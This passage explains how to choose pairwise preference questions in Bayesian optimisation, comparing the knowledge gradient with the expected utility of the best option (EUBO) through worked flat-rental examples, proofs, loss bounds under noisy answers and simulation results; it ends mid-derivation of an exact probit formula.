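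A pairwise query has only two possible answers, so a program can include both, weighted by their probabilities, instead of simulating them. This removes one source of noise. The envelope theorem still applies, so two inner searches give the gradient for a question. However, the program must repeat those searches every time the question changes.

Ungredda and colleagues also describe a hybrid for ratings. It takes five evenly spaced quantiles of the rating, finds the best recommendation for each, and applies the exact formula for lines to those five outcomes. A short list is enough because it contains only outcomes the system might recommend. But the method still runs its inner searches from scratch for each new question.

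### Choosing the question and the recommendations together

*BoTorch*, which presents a software library for Bayesian optimisation, describes a one-shot method that removes the inner searches by treating the later recommendations as extra variables. The program fixes a set of simulated measurements and attaches one recommendation to each. A single optimiser adjusts the next measurement and all the recommendations together. The program then keeps the measurement and discards the recommendations.

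With $d$ inputs and $N$ simulated measurements, the search runs over $d + Nd$ numbers, which is 774 for six inputs and 128 simulated measurements. Ungredda and colleagues point out two sources of bias. First, the simulated measurements stay fixed, so part of the winning question's score may be due to those particular draws. Second, recommendations that are not fully optimised make the score too low.

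A comparison needs only two recommendations, one for each answer. Wu and Gardner use this in their version of the method, which maximises

$$P(x \succ y)\;\mathbb{E}[\,u(z_x) \mid x \succ y\,] \;+\; P(y \succ x)\;\mathbb{E}[\,u(z_y) \mid y \succ x\,]$$

over $x$, $y$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ together. Here $x \succ y$ is the answer that the decision maker prefers $x$, and $z_x$ is what the system would then recommend. Each recommendation appears in only one of the two terms, so the highest total has the best recommendation after each answer. For any given question, that total is $W$.

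In the first flat example, the tenant's choice between the central and the quiet flat had a $W$ of 8.32. With three flats, there are nine ways to recommend one flat for each of the two answers, and they have the following expected utilities.

| | Recommend central after "quiet" | Recommend quiet after "quiet" | Recommend large after "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend central after "central" | 4.20 | 8.32 | 6.82 |
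| Recommend quiet after "central" | 1.28 | 5.40 | 3.90 |
| Recommend large after "central" | 3.78 | 7.90 | 6.40 |

The diagonal entries, 4.20, 5.40 and 6.40, are the expected utilities before the question, because those plans recommend the same flat whatever the tenant says. The highest entry is $W$, so a search that stops too early can underestimate a question's score but can't overestimate it, provided the expected utilities are correct.

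With $d$ inputs, the search runs over $4d$ numbers, so six inputs require 24, compared with 774 in the rating example. Wu and Gardner tested the method on problems with two to seven inputs, so their searches covered 8 to 28 numbers. They also have an exact formula for the expected utilities after each answer under the probit model, so the score needs no simulation once a Gaussian process represents the current beliefs.

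The search can still fail because the combined function may have many local peaks. Some of these are harmless duplicates, since swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the question unchanged and every good question therefore appears twice. Questions about two nearly identical options form a valley of low scores between the two matching peaks, because their answers are nearly random.

If the search starts with both $z_x$ and $z_y$ at the present recommendation, the function has the same value for every question, as on the diagonal of the table. Its gradient then gives no direction for changing the question until the two recommendations have moved apart. It is safer to run the search from several starting points where $z_x$ and $z_y$ differ. A program can then repeat the two inner searches more thoroughly for the best few questions before choosing among them.

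Ungredda and colleagues compared these methods numerically on 100 random test functions with two inputs and 100 with six, allowing 100 measurements per function. Fixed lists of 3 or 10 points did little better than measuring at random, and a list needed 1,000 points to be competitive. Monte Carlo did much better with few draws, but it was slow because it solved the inner searches one after another. The one-shot method was far faster but needed a fairly large number of simulated measurements. Their own hybrid method adjusts a short list of recommendations together with the measurement and applies the exact formula for lines to that list. It took about as long as a fixed list of the same size and worked well with as few as three points.

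These tests had no measurement error, and every method had the correct kernel settings, so the ranking could change in practice. But the tests support the two-recommendation method for comparisons. The combination did well with so few points because it chose them for the specific question and averaged over the answers exactly. The method for comparisons does both, and it never needs more than two recommendations.

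### Comparisons that report a margin

Some comparisons reveal how much better one option is. A football match has a score, and a tenant might say that one flat is better by three points out of ten. If the reported margin equals $u(x)-u(y)$ plus a normally distributed error of variance $\tau^2$, the formula for ratings carries over. Each outcome's expected utility again moves along a line, now with slope

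$$b(z) = \frac{k(z,x)-k(z,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[u(x)-u(y)]+\tau^2}}$$

The program can sort these lines and compute the exact score as before. Doing so for every pair takes $O(M^3 \log M)$ time, a little more than for plain comparisons.

*Knowledge Gradient Procedure to Select the Best System Under Pairwise Comparisons* develops a knowledge gradient for identifying the best option, or the best few, from comparisons with Gaussian noise, and finds that it can still be computed exactly. Groves and Branke had already adapted one-step rules to this kind of data in 2019, according to *Thompson Sampling Procedures for Ranking and Selection with Pairwise Comparisons* (Li, Yücesan and Chen, 2024).

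A margin is easier to handle than two separate ratings. Two ratings involve two random numbers instead of one, so the lines become planes and the sorting formula no longer applies. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (2019) describes a method that has this problem because it measures two options in simulations that share the same random numbers. The method uses only the difference between the two results, which gives a lower bound on the value of the pair, since discarding information can't improve a decision on average.

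A margin adds most to a plain answer when one option has a clear lead. Suppose the only options are the large flat, whose utility the system knows exactly, and the quiet flat, whose utility has variance 2. The error in the tenant's perception of the difference also has variance 2. If the quiet flat trails by only 0.5 in expected utility, a margin has a decision value of 0.198 and a plain answer has 0.186, so the tenant's choice alone provides most of the benefit.

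If the quiet flat's expected utility is 1.5 below the large flat's, the margin is worth 0.029 and the plain answer is worth nothing. The tenant would choose the quiet flat 23% of the time, but that answer would still leave its expected utility 0.17 below the large flat's. About 7% of the time, a reported margin would be large enough to raise the quiet flat's expected utility above the large flat's. A plain answer can't do this because the program has to treat narrow and overwhelming preferences alike.

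Plain answers can therefore leave every question with a score of zero. Li and colleagues saw this often in simulations with 10 to 100 options. They tested a procedure that used the knowledge gradient whenever some pair had a positive score and chose a random pair otherwise. It did only slightly better than always choosing at random. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) also warn, in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, that looking only one step ahead can be especially harmful when answers are binary.

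The simulations were a hard case for the rule because they began with ten answers for every pair, so one more answer could shift beliefs only slightly. The model also learned each pair's winning probability separately, so an answer about one pair gave no information about the others. A Gaussian process also updates beliefs about related outcomes after each answer. In a continuous space, an answer that changes the slope of the posterior mean at its peak, even slightly, also moves the peak, so scores of exactly zero should be much rarer, though scores can still be very small.

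Treating a win-or-lose answer as if it were a margin would allow the convenient Gaussian formulas to be used again, but it can perform badly. Groves and Branke's procedure approximates the beliefs about each pair's winning probability with a normal distribution. Li and colleagues found its results disappointing with win-or-lose answers, especially with 10 and 20 options. The procedure is designed to raise the chance of picking the best option, so this isn't a direct test of the knowledge gradient.

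People find margins hard to give because a margin is a number. If the error in a margin is much larger than the error behind a plain choice, the advantage of asking for margins can disappear. In the example with a gap of 0.5, raising the variance of the error in the margin from 2 to 3 lowers the decision value of asking for the margin from 0.198 to 0.161, which is less than the 0.186 from asking only which flat the tenant prefers.

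## Replacing the score with the expected utility of the better option

Most of the cost of computing $W$ comes from searching for the best recommendation after each possible answer. If the decision maker answers without error, a program can skip that search. It can score each pair by its *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(x),u(y)\} \mid D\big]$$

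Any pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest $W$, and therefore the highest decision value $V$.

Suppose the system gave the tenant a shortlist of two flats and let them move into whichever they preferred. EUBO is what that shortlist would be worth on average. The result was first stated in terms of shortlists, in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010), which showed that the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about. This is surprising because online shops often display several products both to make a sale and to learn what the customer likes, and these aims seem to conflict. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries: There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) presents the same result for minimax regret.

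Lin and colleagues introduced the name EUBO in 2022 and proved the result for pairs of outcomes in a continuous space, under a Gaussian process. Astudillo and colleagues extended that version to questions with $q$ options and called the score qEUBO. Viappiani and Boutilier call the value of a shortlist the expected utility of selection.

In the flat example, the tenant named the wrong flat one time in ten. If they never made a mistake, the three questions would have these scores:

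| Question | Best recommendation after each answer | W | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central or quiet flat? | Central after "central", quiet after "quiet" | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Quiet or large flat? | Quiet after "quiet", central after "large" | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Central or large flat? | Central after "central", quiet after "large" | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The EUBO of the central and quiet flats is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, because each kind of tenant takes the better of the two. This shortlist leaves out the large flat, which the system would recommend if it had to choose a single flat now. The large and quiet flats have the highest individual expected utilities, but their EUBO as a pair is only 8.4.

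Viappiani and Boutilier's laptop example shows the same effect more strongly. The two laptops with moderate speed and battery life have the highest expected utilities, 0.55 each, but a shortlist of both is worth only 0.6. The fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life have expected utilities of only 0.525 each, but a shortlist of those two is worth 1 because every buyer finds exactly what they want.

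### Why the best shortlist is the best question

With error-free answers, the decision maker always picks the better of the two outcomes. The system could simply recommend whatever they pick, which would be worth $\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y)$ on average. $W$ is the value of the best possible plan, so it can't be lower:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y) \le W(x,y)$$

As before, let $z_x$ and $z_y$ be the best recommendations if the decision maker picks $x$ or $y$, so that

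$$W(x,y) = P(x \succ y)\,\mathbb{E}[u(z_x) \mid x \succ y] + P(y \succ x)\,\mathbb{E}[u(z_y) \mid y \succ x]$$

Neither $u(z_x)$ nor $u(z_y)$ can exceed the larger of the two. If we put $\max\{u(z_x),u(z_y)\}$ in place of both, the right side can only rise, and it becomes the average of that maximum over both answers. Therefore

$$W(x,y) \le \mathrm{EUBO}(z_x,z_y)$$

The system can't do better by using an answer to choose between $z_x$ and $z_y$ than by letting the decision maker choose between them directly.

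Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be a pair with the highest EUBO. For any pair $(x,y)$, the two inequalities give

$$W(x,y) \le \mathrm{EUBO}(z_x,z_y) \le \mathrm{EUBO}(x^*,y^*) \le W(x^*,y^*)$$

No pair has a higher $W$ than $(x^*,y^*)$, which proves the result. Putting $(x^*,y^*)$ on the left also shows that its EUBO equals its $W$.

The proof needs both inequalities. If we knew only that EUBO never exceeds $W$, some pair with a low EUBO might still have a much higher $W$ than the pair we chose. We could conclude from $W(x,y) \le \mathrm{EUBO}(z_x,z_y)$ alone that the highest EUBO is at least as large as the highest $W$, but not that asking about the pair with the highest EUBO would be useful.

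The equality at the maximum has two practical consequences. After asking about the pair with the highest EUBO, the system can recommend whichever outcome the decision maker picks, since no other recommendation would have a higher expected utility. To find the decision value of the best question, the system only has to subtract the current highest expected utility from the highest EUBO. In the flat example, this gives 9.2 − 6.4 = 2.8.

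Lin and colleagues assume that the set of outcomes is closed and bounded and that the posterior mean and covariance are continuous, which ensures that some pair attains the highest EUBO. The proof does not depend on a Gaussian process, and Astudillo and colleagues state the result for general priors. Earlier answers may contain errors, as long as the system's beliefs account for that possibility. Only the next answer has to be correct, which is why Wu and Gardner describe EUBO as an approximate knowledge gradient with a noiseless look-ahead step.

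### The scores agree at the maximum, not pair by pair

Suppose each outcome is a number $x$ between −1 and 1 with utility $wx$, where the weight $w$ has a standard normal distribution. The decision maker's favourite outcome is at one end of the scale, but both ends are equally likely. Every outcome has an expected utility of zero.

If the system asks a decision maker to choose between 1 and 0, the answer reveals the sign of $w$. Someone who picks 1 has a positive $w$, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.798$, so the system recommends 1. Someone who picks 0 has a negative $w$, so the system recommends −1, which also has an average utility of 0.798. The question therefore has a $W$ of 0.798. Its EUBO is only 0.399, because the better option for the half of decision makers with a negative $w$ is 0, which has zero utility. The pair 1 and −1 scores 0.798 on both measures.

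Comparing any two different outcomes reveals the sign of $w$, so all such questions have the same $W$. EUBO is 0.399 times the distance between the two outcomes. A question comparing 0.1 and 0 has an EUBO of only 0.04, yet it is as useful as any other. The theorem guarantees that a pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest $W$, but the converse is false.

EUBO can also put pairs in the wrong order. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five items and one unknown weight, the present highest expected utility is 0.55, and five of the ten pairs have these scores:

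| Pair | EUBO | W | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 4 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.124 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.123 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.112 |
| Items 2 and 5 | 0.560 | 0.631 | 0.081 |
| Items 3 and 5 | 0.507 | 0.673 | 0.123 |

Items 3 and 5 have the lowest EUBO of all ten pairs but the second-highest $W$. Subtracting the present highest value, 0.55, from their EUBO would give a negative number, even though this question is almost as good as the best one. The subtraction gives $V$ only for the pair with the highest EUBO.

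This matters when a program doesn't choose freely among all pairs. For example, *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) considers fixing one option, either the last one tried or the best so far, and using EUBO to choose only the other. If item 5 is fixed, EUBO selects item 2 as its partner, which gives the least valuable of the four possible questions. Fixing item 2, which has the highest expected utility, does no harm here, because EUBO and $W$ both select item 1 to go with it. Fixing one option can still make sense if new options are expensive to produce, but the theorem no longer guarantees the best question.

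The theorem also doesn't cover the pairs that score just below the best one. *LILO* (2025), which studies Bayesian optimisation with natural-language feedback, includes a baseline that computes EUBO for every pair and asks about several of the top pairs at once. In the linear example, the pairs scoring just below 1 and −1 would be near copies of that pair, such as 1 and −0.99, so the system could predict the other answers from the first.

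### Which outcomes and which questions the result covers

The proof compares each question with a question about $z_x$ and $z_y$, so the system must be able to ask about any outcome it might recommend. Suppose that in the five-item example the system could recommend any of the five items but could not ask any question involving item 1 or item 4. Of the three remaining pairs, EUBO would choose items 2 and 3, with a decision value of 0.112, but the best question would be about items 3 and 5, with a decision value of 0.123.

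A program should also leave out outcomes it could never recommend. Suppose it added an imaginary flat that every tenant would value at 20. Any pair containing this flat would have an EUBO of 20, far above the 9.2 of the best real pair. But the tenant would always pick the imaginary flat, so the question would have a decision value of zero.

When answers are error-free, the system can leave out imaginary outcomes without making its best question worse. The inequality $W(x,y) \le \mathrm{EUBO}(z_x,z_y)$ holds even if $x$ and $y$ are imaginary, and $z_x$ and $z_y$ are outcomes the system could really recommend, so some question about real outcomes is at least as good as the one about $x$ and $y$. Viappiani and Boutilier note that this is useful in practice because behavioural decision scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical items.

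EUBO applies only to choices among outcomes. It can't score a question such as "Does quiet matter more to you than space?", because the answer doesn't pick out a flat. However, the upper bound on $W$ holds for any question with two possible answers, so no yes-or-no question about features, gambles or anything else can have a higher decision value than the best pairwise query, provided the decision maker can answer that query without error. A question with more than two possible answers can have a higher value, and so can a simpler yes-or-no question if people find the pairwise comparison hard enough to make mistakes.

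### A formula for Gaussian beliefs

When the system's beliefs about two utilities are jointly normal, EUBO has an exact formula. Let $\mu$ be the posterior mean and $k$ the posterior covariance, and define

$$\Delta = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)$$

These are the mean and variance of the difference $u(x)-u(y)$. The larger of two numbers equals one of them plus any amount by which the other exceeds it:

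$$\max\{u(x),u(y)\} = u(y) + \max\{u(x)-u(y),\,0\}$$

The first term on the right has expected value $\mu(y)$. For the second, write the difference as $\Delta + sZ$, where $Z$ is standard normal. It is positive when $Z > -\Delta/s$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\Delta+sZ,\,0\}\big] = \int_{-\Delta/s}^{\infty} (\Delta+sz)\,\phi(z)\,dz = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

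Adding the two terms gives the formula that Lin and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y) = \mu(y) + \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the large, quiet and central flats have expected utilities of 5, 4.5 and 4, with variances of 1, 2 and 4. The utilities of the quiet and central flats have a covariance of −2, and the large flat's utility is unrelated to both. For the quiet and central flats, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 2 + 4 + 4 = 10$, so $s = 3.16$ and $\Delta/s = 0.158$. Then

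$$\mathrm{EUBO} = 4 + 0.5 \times 0.563 + 3.16 \times 0.394 = 5.53$$

Pairing the large flat with the central one scores 5.48, and pairing it with the quiet one scores 5.47. The system should therefore ask about the quiet and central flats, although it would currently recommend the large one. With error-free answers, this question has a decision value of 5.53 − 5 = 0.53.

EUBO rises with both posterior means and with $s$, so it is higher for pairs in which both options look good and it is uncertain which is better. The negative covariance raises the winning pair's EUBO, because a tenant who dislikes one of the flats probably likes the other. If both means equal $\mu$, EUBO reduces to $\mu + 0.399\,s$. In the linear example, $s$ is 2 for the pair 1 and −1, which gives the 0.798 found earlier.

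With 100 outcomes, a program evaluates this formula 4,950 times, once per pair. To find the highest $W$, it would have to check 990,000 expected utilities. With six continuous inputs, it searches over 12 numbers, half as many as when it chooses the question and both recommendations together. It also doesn't need to compute the beliefs that would follow each hypothetical answer.

The formula is only as accurate as the normal approximation to the posterior. If the approximation gives the wrong mean or variance for an outcome, the error affects the score of every pair that includes that outcome.

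### Choosing among more than two options

A question can also ask for the best of several outcomes. For a set $S$ of $k$ options, EUBO becomes the expected value of the highest utility in the set, and the proof works as before with $k$ answers instead of two. The closed form for pairs no longer applies, so Astudillo and colleagues use a sample average. They draw the options' utilities jointly many times, take the highest utility in each draw and average the results. They keep the underlying random numbers fixed while an optimiser adjusts the options, so that new draws don't make the score fluctuate.

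With a finite list of outcomes, the best set is hard to find because there are so many possible sets. A list of 187 flats has 17,391 pairs but more than a million sets of three. Viappiani and Boutilier cite a proof by Price and Messinger that finding the best set is NP-complete when the set size is not fixed, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

A *greedy* method starts with the outcome that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds the outcome that raises EUBO most until the set is full. It needs only about $kn$ evaluations of EUBO to choose $k$ of $n$ outcomes.

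The greedy method works well because EUBO is *submodular*, meaning that adding an option to a set never raises EUBO more than adding it to a subset of that set. Under any one utility function, a new option raises the maximum only by the amount it exceeds the best option already there. The larger set's best option is at least as good as the subset's, so the gain can't be larger. Averaging over utility functions preserves this property. In the flat example, EUBO is 6.4 for the best single flat, 9.2 for the best pair and 9.6 for all three.

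Submodularity also saves computation, because an option's gain in an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The program can therefore check options in order of their earlier gains, largest first, and stop once the next upper limit is below the best gain found in this round.

For error-free answers, Viappiani and Boutilier use a classic theorem to show that the greedy set achieves at least

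$$1-\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the highest possible EUBO. This is 75% for pairs, 70% for sets of three and close to 63% for large sets. The same fraction applies to $W$, because the $W$ of the greedy set is at least its EUBO and the two scores have the same maximum.

This guarantee applies to total utility, not to the gain from asking, so it can hold even when the chosen question adds little. In the flat example, 75% of 9.2 is 6.9, only 0.5 more than the 6.4 the system can get without asking anything, while the best question adds 2.8. The guarantee also assumes that no utility is negative, which a Gaussian process doesn't ensure. In the linear example, every outcome has an expected utility of zero, so the greedy method might pick outcome 0 first and then outcome 1. The EUBO of that pair would be 0.399, half the maximum.

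The greedy sets are often better questions than their EUBO suggests. In the linear example, the pair 1 and 0 still has the highest possible $W$. For the flats, the greedy method picks the large flat and then the quiet one. This pair has an EUBO of 8.4, but it also has the highest $W$, 9.2. The guarantee doesn't reflect this because it uses EUBO as a lower bound on $W$.

*Query iteration* starts with a complete set and improves it. The program replaces each option with the one it would recommend if the decision maker picked that option. Suppose it starts with the central and large flats. If the decision maker picked the central flat, the program would recommend that same flat, so it stays in the set. If the decision maker picked the large flat, the program would recommend the quiet one, so the quiet flat replaces the large one. The result is the best pair, and another round would not change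 it.

This replacement is the step from $(x,y)$ to $(z_x,z_y)$ in the proof, so with error-free answers it can never lower EUBO or $W$. Each round requires only $k$ belief updates and $k$ searches through the outcomes. A round can also be used to check the pair returned by a numerical optimiser, because if it raises that pair's EUBO, the pair did not maximise EUBO.

Query iteration can get stuck. If no answer to the starting question would change the present recommendation, every option turns into that recommendation and the program has nothing to ask. To prevent this, Viappiani and Boutilier start with the present recommendation, draw a utility function at random from the current beliefs and add the best outcome under that function. They redraw if this outcome isn't strictly better than those already in the set. The starting set is worth more than the present recommendation alone, and query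 iteration never lowers the set's value. It therefore can't end with only the present recommendation, though it can still stop at a set that is not the best.

### How the shortcuts performed in simulations

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report how long each method took to choose a set:

| Number of outcomes | Highest W, checking every set | Highest EUBO, checking every set | Greedy | Query iteration |
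|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 1,815 seconds | 405 seconds | 1.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 506 | 2 weeks | 2 days | 0.93 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Replacing $W$ with EUBO made the exhaustive search about 4.5 times faster for 187 outcomes and 7 times faster for 506. In general, dropping the inner search could speed up the calculation by a factor equal to the number of outcomes. The speedup was probably smaller here because the inner search was already fast. The utilities were weighted sums of features, so a program could average the weights once after each hypothetical answer and calculate every expected utility from that average. The greedy method and query iteration saved far more time by not checking every set.

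In the 2020 experiments, the exhaustive search for the best pair by EUBO took 2.6 seconds for 187 outcomes and 41 seconds for 506, while the greedy method took 0.06 seconds for both. With the greedy method, updating the beliefs therefore takes longer than choosing the pair. The program represented the beliefs with 50,000 sampled utility functions and had to draw new ones every four to eight questions, which took 30 to 60 seconds each time.

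Viappiani and Boutilier tested the quality of the questions on simulated people with random utility functions, averaging the results over 20 to 50 of them. One set of outcomes came from a real database of 187 student rentals described by ten features, such as price, size and distance to the university. With error-free pairwise queries, the greedy method did almost as well as the exhaustive search, finding the best rental in roughly 10 to 15 questions. Query iteration was somewhat slower. With three options per question, showing the three rentals with the highest expected utilities worked poorly in the early rounds but later caught up with query iteration.

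They also tested the methods with answers that followed the logistic model. The greedy method still chose its questions as if the answers would be error-free, and further tests showed no advantage in building the errors into its score. With three rentals per question, the greedy method found the best rental after 5 questions when answers were fairly reliable ($\gamma = 20$) and after about 12 when they were less reliable ($\gamma = 5$). Query iteration took 8 and 10 questions, respectively.

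The greedy method did worse on the 506 items of the Boston housing dataset, with pairwise queries and the less reliable answers. It usually found the best item, but in a few runs it was still stuck on a worse one after 30 questions. Query iteration did well in the same test. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the theoretical guarantees for the greedy method may not be enough in practice.

These simulations gave the system the correct prior, which a real system wouldn't have. They also compared the methods mainly with one another and with random questions. They support using the greedy method or query iteration instead of exhaustive search, but they don't show whether EUBO chooses better questions than rules based on other principles.

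## Allowing for errors in the answers

EUBO assumes that the decision maker always picks the better option. The four-option example shows the effect of occasional errors. With probability 0.7, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. Otherwise, A is worth 4 and B is worth 9. The system would now recommend A, which has an expected utility of 8.2. With error-free answers, the question about A and B has a decision value of 1.5.

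Suppose instead that the decision maker names the wrong option 10% of the time. They answer "B" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and B is the better option in only 79% of those cases. After that answer, B's expected utility is 8.38 instead of 9, still far above A's 5.24, so the system switches to B. After the answer "A", A's expected utility is 9.73. The question therefore has a $W$ of 0.66 × 9.73 + 0.34 × 8.38 = 9.27 and a decision value of 1.07.

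Switching to B gains 5 if the answer "B" is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. With an error rate of $e$, the decision value is therefore

$$V = 0.3(1-e)\times 5 - 0.7e\times 4 = 1.5 - 4.3e$$

until it reaches zero, at an error rate of about 35%. From there up to 50%, the answer "B" is too unreliable to act on, and the system recommends A whatever the decision maker says.

| Wrong answers | W | V | EUBO |
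|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.70 | 1.50 | 9.70 |
| 10% | 9.27 | 1.07 | 9.70 |
| 20% | 8.84 | 0.64 | 9.70 |
| 30% | 8.41 | 0.21 | 9.70 |
| 40% | 8.20 | 0 | 9.70 |

EUBO stays at 9.7 because it is the average of the larger utility, and the answer model appears nowhere in its formula.

In this example EUBO still selects the right question, because no other question has any value. But subtracting 8.2 from 9.7 gives an estimated gain of 1.5 at every error rate. A program that used this estimate to decide whether a question was worth asking could keep asking when the answers no longer help.

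### The value of the option actually picked

We can include the errors by averaging the utility of the option that the decision maker actually picks:

$$\mathrm{Chosen}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(x \text{ over } y)\,u(x) + P(y \text{ over } x)\,u(y)\big]$$

The answer model gives the probability of each answer, which depends on the utilities. Mistakes can only lower the average utility of the option the decision maker picks, so this average never exceeds EUBO. It never exceeds $W$ either, because the system can always recommend the option the decision maker picks.

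With a constant error rate $e$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Chosen}(x,y) = (1-2e)\,\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y) + e\,\big(\mu(x)+\mu(y)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the posterior expected utility. The second term favours pairs in which both options are good on average, since a mistake then costs less.

The argument that linked EUBO to $W$ works for this score too. As before, let $z_x$ and $z_y$ be the best recommendations after each answer. Under any utility function, the system makes one of these recommendations with probability $1-e$ and the other with probability $e$. At best, it makes the better one with probability $1-e$, as it would if the decision maker chose between $z_x$ and $z_y$ directly. So if any question is worth asking, the pair with the highest value of Chosen has the highest $W$. Astudillo and colleagues point out that Viappiani and Boutilier chose questions this way, by looking for the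 best set to recommend, and that this can select different questions from EUBO when answers contain errors.

Under the logistic and probit models the argument fails, because $z_x$ and $z_y$ may be closer in utility than $x$ and $y$ and therefore harder to tell apart. The best question can then be one that the decision maker finds easy, even if the system would recommend neither option. The example with five items and one unknown weight shows this under the logistic model:

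| | Items 1 and 4 | Items 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| EUBO | 0.674 | 0.661 |
| V, error-free answers | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| V, logistic noise of 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| V, logistic noise of 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

EUBO selects items 1 and 4 at every noise level. When the noise level is 1, asking about items 3 and 4 is worth twice as much. The utilities of items 3 and 4 can differ by as much as 1, compared with 0.68 for items 1 and 4, so the answer is more reliable. After either answer, the system would recommend item 1 or item 2.

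### How much EUBO can lose

EUBO can choose the wrong question, but the resulting loss is limited. Suppose the decision maker's utilities for the two options differ by $d$. A mistake loses $d$ in utility, so the expected loss is $d$ times the probability of a mistake. As $d$ grows, a mistake loses more utility but becomes less likely, so the expected loss peaks at an intermediate value of $d$.

Lin and colleagues worked out a limit for the probit model, in which the chance of a mistake is $\Phi(-d/(\sqrt{2}\,\lambda))$. Writing $g = d/(\sqrt{2}\,\lambda)$, the expected cost is

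$$\sqrt{2}\,\lambda\; g\,\Phi(-g) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lambda\;\frac{g\,e^{-g^2/2}}{2} \;\le\; \frac{e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lambda \;\approx\; 0.43\,\lambda$$

The first step uses a standard upper bound on the tail of the normal distribution, and the second holds because $g\,e^{-g^2/2}$ is largest at $g = 1$. Since the resulting bound holds for every utility gap, it also holds on average, so Chosen is at most $0.43\lambda$ below EUBO.

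If $(x^*,y^*)$ is the pair with the highest EUBO, then

$$W(x^*,y^*) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Chosen}(x^*,y^*) \;\ge\; \mathrm{EUBO}(x^*,y^*) - 0.43\,\lambda$$

No pairwise query has a $W$ above $\mathrm{EUBO}(x^*,y^*)$, whether or not the answers contain errors. So asking about the pair with the highest EUBO gives a $W$ at most $0.43\lambda$ below that of the best query.

Astudillo and colleagues prove a similar result for the logistic model. With $g = d/\lambda$, the expected cost of a mistake is

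$$\lambda\,\frac{g}{1+e^{g}}$$

The loss is highest at $g \approx 1.28$, where the decision maker is wrong 22% of the time and the loss is $0.28\lambda$. For a question with $q$ options, the loss is at most $\lambda L_W((q-1)/e)$, where $L_W$ is the Lambert function and $L_W(a)$ is the number $w$ that solves $w e^w = a$. This limit is $0.46\lambda$ for three options and $0.60\lambda$ for four.

It would be a mistake to conclude from 0.43 and 0.28 that EUBO copes better with logistic errors. The two papers use the same letter for different noise scales:

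| | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of λ | Standard deviation of the normal error in each perceived utility | Scale of the Gumbel error in each perceived utility |
| Wrong answers when the utilities differ by λ | 24% | 27% |
| Utility gap that gives 10% wrong answers | 1.81λ | 2.20λ |
| Proved limit on the loss | 0.43λ | 0.28λ |
| Limit as a share of that gap | 24% | 13% |

Most of the remaining difference comes from how the two limits are proved. The logistic calculation finds the exact maximum of the expected loss, but the probit calculation uses an upper bound on the normal tail that is far from tight. The true maximum of $g\,\Phi(-g)$ is 0.170, so $0.24\lambda$ would also be a valid limit for the probit model. That limit is 13% of the gap at which 10% of answers are wrong, the same percentage as for the logistic model.

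These limits are useful only when the noise is small compared with the gains from asking. In the five-item example with a logistic noise level of 1, the limit is 0.28. This exceeds the decision value of the best question with error-free answers, which is 0.124, so the limit gives no useful guarantee. The actual loss is 0.010. In simulations by Astudillo and colleagues, EUBO had its largest lead over other rules at the lowest of three noise levels, as the limits would suggest, but it was still ahead at the highest.

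Neither limit applies to a constant error rate, because the loss from a mistake then grows with the utility gap and has no maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simulations by Lin and colleagues in which the simulated decision makers picked the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap. That rate matched the errors in the pilot studies at Meta. The results were similar when the errors followed the probit model.

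### The exact score for probit answers

To account fully for errors, a program must calculate the expected utility of every outcome after each possible answer. Wu and Gardner note that researchers had considered this calculation intractable for a Gaussian process because a comparison makes the posterior non-Gaussian. In a preprint dated February 2026, Wu and Gardner showed that the probit model gives a simple formula for it.

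Under the probit model, the decision maker picks $x$ if

$$T = u(x) - u(y) + \varepsilon > 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. This is Wu and Gardner's $\sigma$, which measures the error in the difference and equals $\sqrt{2}$ times Lin and colleagues' $\lambda$. If the current beliefs are Gaussian, $T$ is also normal. Its mean is $\Delta = \mu(x)-\mu(y)$ and its variance is $s^2+\sigma^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of $u(x)-u(y)$. Define

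$$v = \sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\Delta}{v}, \qquad b(z) = \frac{k(z,x)-k(z,y)}{v}$$

The chance that the decision maker picks $x$ is $\Phi(t)$. If they do, the system learns that $T$ is positive, which raises its expected value from $\Delta$ to $\Delta + v\,\phi(t)/\Phi(t)$. The utility of any outcome $z$ is jointly normal with $T$, so its expected value changes by $b(z)/v$ for every unit that $T$ rises. This gives

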